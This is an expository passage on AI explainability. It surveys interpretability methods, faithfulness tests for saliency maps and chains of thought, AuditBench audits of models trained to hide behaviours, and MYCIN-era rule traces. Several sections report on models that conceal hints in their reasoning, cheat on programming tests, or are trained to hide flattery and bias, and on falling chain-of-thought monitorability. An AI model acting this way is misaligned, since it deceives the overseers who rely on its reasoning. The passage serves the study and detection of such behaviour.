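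A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This eases the problem of unfamiliar features at the smallest scale, but not the problem of model size, because a reader would still need a separate explanation for each parameter and an account of how the parameters work together.

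### Features that have words

Another study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts with words and looks for the activity that corresponds to them. Gurnee and colleagues introduce the *Jacobian lens*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculate how much a small change in internal activity would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one pattern of activity per token. Comparing the model's current activity with these patterns produces a ranked list of words.

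When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal activity includes a pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

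The method makes the size problem much easier, because only about 25 of the word patterns are meaningfully active at a time and reading them does not require a dictionary with millions of items. Hugging Face's blog post about the method, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

These patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but some tasks depend on them disproportionately. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. Replacing the word-pattern part with another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5 per cent, although it contained about 93 per cent of the variation.

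For other tasks, the word patterns hardly matter. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must represent the language in another way that the lens does not reveal.

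In another example, the model can continue a text and break each line at about the right width, yet no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear. Changing those numbers altered the model's answer but had no effect on where it broke its lines.

The lens largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar features because it searches only for features that correspond to existing words. But a concept such as "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) appears as two separate words, since no single token covers it. The list does not show how its words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a question, a fact or a mistake. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly uninterpretable, and even in later layers Gurnee and colleagues sometimes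 find words that make no sense to them. They do not know whether these words are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content that they fail to recognise.

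## Tests of explanations where the right answer is known

To test whether an explanation is faithful, experimenters must already know what drove the model's output, so they create cases with a known answer. They plant a cause and check whether it appears in the explanation, or they alter the model in a known way and check whether the explanation changes.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which developers train a network to find cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The centre prints a small timestamp on its images. Most images with a timestamp show cancer, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. Developers often check for such mistakes with saliency maps, but if a map missed the timestamp, they would wrongly believe the network wasn't relying on it.

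A popular shortcut for testing an explanation is to delete the features it ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. This can fail even for a simple rule, such as a lender refusing anyone who has either of two warning signs. If an applicant has both, deleting one doesn't change the refusal, so the test wrongly suggests that the deleted sign was irrelevant.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took networks trained to recognise images and replaced their parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. They redrew the saliency maps after each stage. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

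Randomizing the network's parameters changed the maps of the plain gradient. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random.

Integrated gradients gave a more misleading result. The signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, stopped corresponding to the original map almost as soon as the scrambling began. But the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several more stages, because the method multiplies its scores by the pixel values, which carries the photograph's shapes into the map. Someone who looked only at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

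In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Its maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

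The test can only rule methods out, since a map that changes with the parameters may still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its new type of image classifier pass it.

### Planting a cause in the data

Experimenters can test whether a method highlights the right features if they have a model and know which features it relies on. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built data and models in which some features mattered more than others by design, and found that certain methods tended to credit features that mattered less. But a model may not use a feature that experimenters plant in its data, even if the feature is useful. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) gave photographs of dogs and birds backgrounds that matched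 the animal perfectly, and treated the background as the right answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these photographs, it could also classify the animals without the backgrounds.

Zhou and colleagues closed this loophole by randomly assigning one of two new labels to each photograph in a set showing two similar bird species. They then altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours. The species was now unrelated to the label, so a network could get nearly every answer right only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

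A faithful map of these 70 networks should put almost all of its score in the area of the alteration. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its score in areas that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map. The maps were often worse at explaining why a photograph without a watermark got its label, because the label depended on something missing from the image. No method reliably picked out the less visible alterations, which a developer is least likely to notice unaided.

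In a further experiment, the species kept some predictive value. Suppose it gives the right label 70 per cent of the time, the watermark gives it every time, and guessing gives it half the time. SHAP's rule of averaging over every order then says how to divide the credit:

- The watermark adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the species, an average of 40.
- The species adds 20 points if it comes first and nothing after the watermark, an average of 10.

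The watermark should therefore get at least 80 per cent of the credit, and its share should fall as the species becomes more informative. SHAP is meant to approximate these values. Its scores for watermarks fell as expected, but its scores for the other alterations did not.

A similar problem appeared with text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network predicted the labels correctly more than 97 per cent of the time, which it could do only by using these articles. Many researchers had used a network's *attention weights*, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, to measure each word's importance. But the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the weight, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. One likely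 reason is that the network combined each word with its neighbours before applying the weights, so information about an article could reach the summary through other words.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen explanation method before using it on the model they care about. To do this, developers should train another model that has to use a known feature and see whether the method finds that feature.

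### Different methods, different explanations

Most developers have no planted cause to check against, but they can compare several methods on the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) did this for six attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time.

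The methods agreed more on tables with few features. Even so, for a network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data on reoffending, ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave partly reversed rankings for some defendants. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case, agreed closely when both scored whole regions of the picture (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

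Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. In the three-neuron loan network, SHAP gives the applicant's one year in her job a score of +4.40 compared with the typical borrower's five. The gradient is −1.7, because each further year would lower her score. The gradient also depends on units. It is 13.5 when debts are recorded as a share of income, which makes debt look far more important than time in the job, but 0.135 when the same debts are recorded in percentage points.

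Users sometimes favour plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. A data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against, and said that only the first made the prediction trustworthy. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often met such disagreements between methods. In a separate survey, 86 per cent of the responses about how to settle them were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that the respondent had none.

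Even a correct score for one case can mislead readers about others. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) examined a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48. More positive words, such as "flawless", scored at least as high only 3.1 per cent of the time, although a reader might expect them to. A rule that held in 90 per cent of cases had to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be of much use.

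### A language model's own account

A chain of thought seems to avoid these problems because it sets out steps to the answer in plain language. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that a quarter of the papers it examined, and 38 per cent of those on medical AI, treat chains of thought as a way to interpret a model.

A chain of thought looks like a rule trace, but its steps are much more loosely connected to the answer. A rule engine can refuse a loan only by applying a rule, and the trace records that rule. A language model reads its own text as it writes, so the written steps can influence the answer. But the answer also depends on internal activity that the text may leave out, so the written steps may not be what determined it.

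According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration, in 2023, that models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. They added cues to prompts to push models towards a particular answer, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an opinion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their explanations gave other reasons.

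In 2025 Chen and colleagues turned this into a measurement for *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their method and repeats it on newer models. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to another option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter concludes that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

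Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this option before
- a visual pattern that marks the option
- an answer key in the question's hidden data
- information about what an automatic grader expects
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so more detail was not a sign that an explanation was faithful. After further training with rewards that made models rely on hints more, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

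### How much depends on the judge

Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions, using his own wording of the six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 per cent of cases on average. Each model answered each version only once, so some switches may have happened by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain most of them, because the models got between 68 and 91 per cent of the original questions right.

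Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. He asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also used a two-stage check. It first counted any chain of thought with a telling phrase, such as a reference to the professor, as acknowledging the hint, then sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the visual hint, which rarely changed an answer.

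| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the two-stage check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

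The gap for the professor's opinion is large because an explanation can mention a hint without identifying it as an influence on the answer. A model might write that a professor favours option B, then give a seemingly independent argument for B, without ever stating that the professor's view decided the answer. The phrase search would accept this explanation, but a judge who asks what the answer depended on might not.

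As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only about 7 per cent of the variation, so larger models did not give clearly less faithful accounts in this test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Faithfulness rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model, which makes them hard to compare across studies.

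People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

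### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. They took chains of thought that failed the hint test, produced by three small models, and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in some. Where the answer changed, the written reasoning had contributed to it even though it did not mention the hint.

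Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question. With 16 attempts, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once. The other two stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in hidden data or a visual mark. They conclude that some explanations that appear unfaithful are only incomplete.

This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a false account. But a reader normally sees one answer, not 16, and the fact left out is the one that reversed it. If a loan system wrote three paragraphs about an applicant's income and left out the missed payment that led to the refusal, it would mislead her even if all three paragraphs were true.

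Another reply is that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that developers mainly need enough information to notice dangerous behaviour, and reports experiments suggesting that chains of thought may provide it. Using a hint that gives away the answer takes no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything about the hint. But if a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write those steps down where a reader can see them.

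Emmons and colleagues found support for this in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot later repeated the test on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When a hint required computation, they chose the hinted answer about as often as they did without any hint. Dhoot takes this to confirm that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks. The result is encouraging for monitoring, but the models hardly used the harder hints, so it offers little evidence about whether they would have acknowledged using them.

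The argument also assumes that models can't do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and this may change. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

### Searching for a behaviour that someone trained in

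Hint tests check whether a model reports a cause the experimenter already has in mind. An auditor usually knows less at the start and has to discover what is wrong. To test this kind of auditing, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, for instance, while others criticise specific AI laws or give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

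Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Many revealed it when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further to conceal it, using either a milder or a stronger method.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the test, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of target model and tool had 16 runs.

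| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied fragments of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages that the target writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied openings that the target's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a wide range of prompts, written by a separate language model, to get the target to produce revealing text. They need no access to the target's parameters. In one case, the target wrote messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it found the biased feedback.

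Tools that examine or change internal activity did worse. Sparse autoencoders were of little help overall, though useful in some cases. With one group of models that criticised AI laws, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active items about regulation. With models trained to cheat on programming tests, the tool showed relevant items about the format of programming problems, but the investigator did not see what they meant. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of such tools.

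Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained to adopt and conceal the behaviour. Across all the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs with models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. For models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, the rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chatting alone by more than about two percentage points. In a similar 2025 study that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but the study tested only one model, and the teams could not repeat the search once they knew the answer.

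### Planted and natural causes

An experimenter who plants a cause knows what to look for, and often where. Young could search for the word "professor" because he had mentioned a professor in the prompt. Nobody could write such a search for the cue that lets networks predict race from X-rays, because it hasn't been identified. Planted causes also tend to act alone. The coin tosses in the bird experiment left the networks with one useful feature, whereas a lender's model may combine hundreds of weak ones. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely artificial data and networks to get exact answers, acknowledges that its tests may seem primitive compared with real ones.

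Success rates in these tests may be too high or too low as estimates for natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that developed gradually throughout training. But they also trained their models to hide the behaviour, and many natural faults are not hidden in this way. Failures are more informative, because if a saliency method misses a watermark when nothing else could have decided the label, developers have good reason not to rely on that method for subtler cues.

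*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, with nothing planted in them, in a relatively small percentage of responses. This rate is lower than the hint tests might suggest, but it includes only the cases the researchers could detect.

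## Case histories: what expert systems' rule traces left out

A rule-based system can record each rule as it applies it, and this trace shows how it reached a decision. Designers of *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, relied on such traces in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the first expert systems was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built to identify the organisms behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Its traces accurately showed, in English, which rules it had used, but they left out much of what a medical student needed in order to learn from them.

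### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected all the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If it had not yet established whether a condition held, it made that a new goal and tried further rules or asked the doctor. Most conclusions carried a *certainty factor*, a number showing how strongly the rule supported them, with 1 meaning certainty.

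MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in computer code to help find errors. The team realised that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Randall Davis then developed it into two commands, WHY and HOW. In a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

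*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. MYCIN's rules used only 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule automatically. During a consultation, it also built a *history tree* of its goals, listing the rules it had tried for each one. If a rule had failed, the tree recorded which condition had caused the failure. A goal that arose while MYCIN was checking a rule went below that rule in the tree. WHY moved up the tree, from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down, from a conclusion to its support.

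In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037. The program had already established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strong evidence (certainty factor 0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moved up a level in the chain of rules and showed that Rule 003 would use the family to help identify the organism.

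The doctor then asked HOW the program had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cited Rule 027, which supported that conclusion with a strength of 0.8 and the alternative, that it grew only without oxygen, with a strength of 0.2. When the doctor asked the same about the staining test, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

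Because the history tree included failures, MYCIN could also answer some "why not" questions. For example, a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but its second condition required a round organism, and this one was definitely a rod. A log of applied rules would not have included Rule 033.

Such an answer is only part of a contrastive explanation, because it names one condition that blocked the alternative when the rule's other conditions might have failed too. Getting even that much could take more than one question. When a doctor asked whether MYCIN had obtained a blood count, the reply was that the count would have been needed only to decide whether the organism was a contaminant, and that this question had never arisen. To learn why it hadn't, the doctor had to ask again and pick a rule from a list of six.

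### Teaching students from the rules

MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations, so its rules looked like good teaching material. William Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach them to medical students. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls it "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. He shows what was missing with Rule 543, which has four conditions:

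1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

MYCIN could print this rule and show how it had established each condition. It could not explain why steroid use is evidence for these three organisms. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The people who wrote the rule had not put this reasoning into the program, which did not even contain a statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

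The trace also did not explain the order of the conditions. MYCIN checked them in the order they were written, so the authors put meningitis before bacterial infection to make it settle the general diagnosis before the specific one. About 40 rules began with the same three conditions for this purpose. A trace shows these three in the same way as the fourth condition, the only one that Rule 543 is really about.

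Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, has a condition that is even easier to misread. The rule checks whether the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. The rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so the age condition avoids a pointless question. A student could easily mistake the age condition for medical evidence about meningitis.

The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead a student looking for a diagnostic plan. MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, so in one consultation Rules 511, 533, 535 and 578 led it to ask about neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, and later burns. Clancey adds in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the same study, that this order depended only on when the team had entered each rule. If a student asked why MYCIN considered alcohol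 before steroids, the only true answer would be that the alcohol rule had a lower number (535) than the steroid rule (543). The team had a medical reason, which it did not record, for the order of conditions within a rule, but it had no medical reason for the order of the rules.

### The medicine behind one line

Another of MYCIN's rules tells it not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. Clancey spells out the argument behind it:

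1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to growing bone, a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

The rule contains only the first and last steps, and a doctor may need the steps between them in an unusual case. If the infection could kill the child, stained teeth are the lesser harm, and a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can decide to break it.

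Knowing the reasons behind the rules also helps when the rules do not fit a case. Clancey recalls an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where the organism lives. Unusual winds had carried it to them. An expert who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them with its rules.

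The explanation could always include more steps, such as which ions take part in the binding, and it would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already accept, such as the idea that a child should not have black teeth.

An explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful. A program that printed the explanation next to the rule would justify good advice with a false reason.

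When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey concludes that most of the rules are not shortened versions of reasoning that the experts consciously go through. A justification therefore shows why a rule is sound, not how the program, or even the expert, reached the decision.

Clancey finds that the rules that need a real argument are those about causes, such as the ones for steroids and tetracycline. "If the patient is male, he is not pregnant" needs no defence, and for a rule that follows from a definition, the definition is enough.

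### Keeping the reasons when the program is written

Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) tackled the same problem in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not much larger than its effective one. The older version, the Digitalis Advisor, explained itself by translating its code and the record of its steps into English. To explain how it had allowed for one patient's thyroid condition, it listed four steps: it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list of reasons. Three of these steps are bookkeeping, and none states plainly that the program was going to lower the dose.

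Programmers can write explanations by hand and store them with the code, but Swartout points out that someone may later change the code and forget the text. The programmers would also have to foresee every question. He decided instead to have a program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This program, XPLAIN, uses a store of medical facts and a separate store of general methods. To write part of the advisor, it proceeds as follows:

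1. It starts with the goal of giving digitalis and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning.
2. It finds a method for that goal. The method covers any finding that can combine with a drug to cause a dangerous change, and it prescribes a lower dose when the finding is present.
3. It searches the medical facts for such findings and discovers two, low potassium and high calcium.
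4. It writes a check for each one and records the method and the facts behind it.

The finished advisor uses this record to answer a doctor who asks why it needs a patient's potassium level. Low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. The advisor therefore lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks why it needs the calcium level, it gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

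This justification is likely to be faithful, because XPLAIN used those facts and that method to produce the code. But the method calls for a lower dose without specifying the amount, and XPLAIN asks the developer for numerical weights where it needs them. The record would therefore contain no medical reason for a number such as 0.75, the older advisor's reduction factor for high calcium.

The main drawback is that someone has to write down the facts and methods before the program exists. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of the advisor, but not all, and he set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, such as how to choose between different ways of writing the same step. XPLAIN also couldn't clear up confusion about what words meant. In informal trials of the older advisor, one user was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

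### Stating the strategy separately

Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which separates the strategy for diagnosis from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes its 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 *metarules*, which determine what the program does next. None of these mentions medicine. One metarule makes the program follow up a newly reported symptom by asking about its characteristics.

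NEOMYCIN could therefore explain why it asked a question when it did. When a patient reported a headache, the program asked how severe it was. If the doctor typed WHY, it replied that it was trying to characterise the information it had just received. If the doctor kept typing WHY, it gave broader aims. These answers were faithful because the metarules controlled the order of the questions.

To separate the strategy, the researchers had to work out what each condition in MYCIN's rules was for, which took many hours of consulting the people who wrote the rules. Clancey also credits part of MYCIN's success to its simple, uniform rules, which the team could write and test quickly. Asking experts to sort their knowledge into types as they go would add to their work.

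Hasling and colleagues note that NEOMYCIN could not justify its metarules or explain their order. Its explanations could also be as cluttered as the rule traces they replaced. When a doctor asked how it was testing for tuberculosis, four of the eight steps it listed were "Gave thorough consideration to any recent findings" or the same step yet to be done. In trials, users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could make much sense of the strategy.

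### Writing a new account for the reader

MYCIN usually displayed one rule at a time, so a reader who wanted the whole argument had to piece it together. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe BLAH, an alternative that could summarise a chain of reasoning in a single statement. Its design drew on studies of how people explain decisions to each other. For example, it gave the differences between options before the similarities.

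Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype adjusts its explanations to the user. Each concept has scores for complexity and importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program leaves out concepts that are too simple or too complex for the user, unless they are especially important.

In their example, seven links connect overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones. A user at level 3 sees only two steps: overactive glands raise the calcium in the blood, and high blood calcium causes stones. A user who asks for more detail sees four. No single rule connects the glands directly to blood calcium, so the program combines several rules to produce that statement.

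This account skips steps but is still faithful, since both statements follow from the chain. However, it leaves out how uncertain the chain is. The links have certainty factors between 0.5 and 1, yet the sample explanations present every link as an unqualified cause.

An explanation can also contain more than the trace. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis by relating them to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site, multiply and cause symptoms. For an alcoholic patient, it explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the body's defences. MYCIN had used none of this to reach its conclusion. The explanation justifies the rule well, but it would be unfaithful as a record of MYCIN's reasoning.

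This distinction matters most when the program is wrong. Suppose a typo in Rule 543 had given *Pseudomonas* a certainty factor of 0.9 instead of 0.1. A new account based on medical knowledge would still explain convincingly how steroids make such an infection possible, and the doctor might accept the advice, but the trace would show the 0.9. Any system that writes new accounts should therefore keep the trace available and mark which statements come from it.

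### When a language model rewrites the trace

Developers can now give a rule trace to a language model and ask for a letter in plain English, so they don't have to write templates or score concepts for complexity. But nothing guarantees that the letter will match the rules, whereas MYCIN's templates ensured that its English did.

A language model that rewrote the loan applicant's trace as a letter could easily write that her missed payment counted against her, although it had no effect on the rule-based system's refusal. The letter would be unfaithful even though every fact in it came from the trace. The model could also add a plausible reason for the 40 per cent limit that has nothing to do with why this lender chose it.

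Any measured error rate for such letters would depend on which of these mistakes the test could detect. Comparing a letter with the trace would catch a missed payment that the model had made up, but not a false claim that a real missed payment affected the decision. To catch that, the developer has to run the rules again without the missed payment and see whether the decision changes. A made-up reason for the limit could be caught only by comparing the letter with the lender's own records. The first two checks take little effort for a rule-based system.

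### What applies to other rule engines

Most of the gaps in MYCIN's traces can appear in any rule engine that prints the rules it applied. The trace lists a condition without showing whether it is evidence, sets the context or prevents a pointless question. Developers could label each condition when they write the rule, which should take far less work than asking its authors years later. They also have to decide whether to record failed rules, because a log of only the applied rules isn't enough to answer "why not" questions without further analysis. If developers set priorities to control which rule runs first, they need to record the reasons for them too.

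Other difficulties came from medicine. MYCIN's rules of thumb often summarised poorly understood biology. Clancey explains that its certainty factors reflected both the strength of the evidence for a disease and the importance of considering that disease when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* in Rule 543 is therefore not a 40 per cent chance, and no trace could separate the evidence in that number from the caution.

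A lending policy or a benefit regulation usually has a written source, so developers can attach a reference to each rule without questioning experts. The loan applicant could then see who set the 40 per cent limit and where to challenge it.

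## Experiments with people: what readers can follow and use

Telling the loan applicant who set the 40 per cent limit, and why, would help her only if she could follow the reason and use it. Some experiments measure whether readers like an explanation or accept the advice that comes with it. Others measure whether readers can predict what the system will do or notice when it is wrong. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

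### Accepting the advice

In the mid-1990s there was little evidence that explanations affected whether users accepted an expert system's advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated auditing system. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and the justification, which MYCIN's traces had left out, changed the auditors' attitudes most.

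However, people can accept advice without understanding it. Ye and Johnson expect their results to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement and nobody can readily check whether they are right. In such fields, a good justification could also make bad advice more acceptable, and a change in attitude does not show whether the auditors could have told good advice from bad.

Users' opinion of one quality of a system can also affect how they rate another. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that users rated an expert system as easier to use when it gave justifications, although the justifications did not affect ease of use. It also found that a single extra keystroke may affect whether people look at an explanation. Doctors using MYCIN had to type WHY or HOW to get one.

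### Longer rules and new terms

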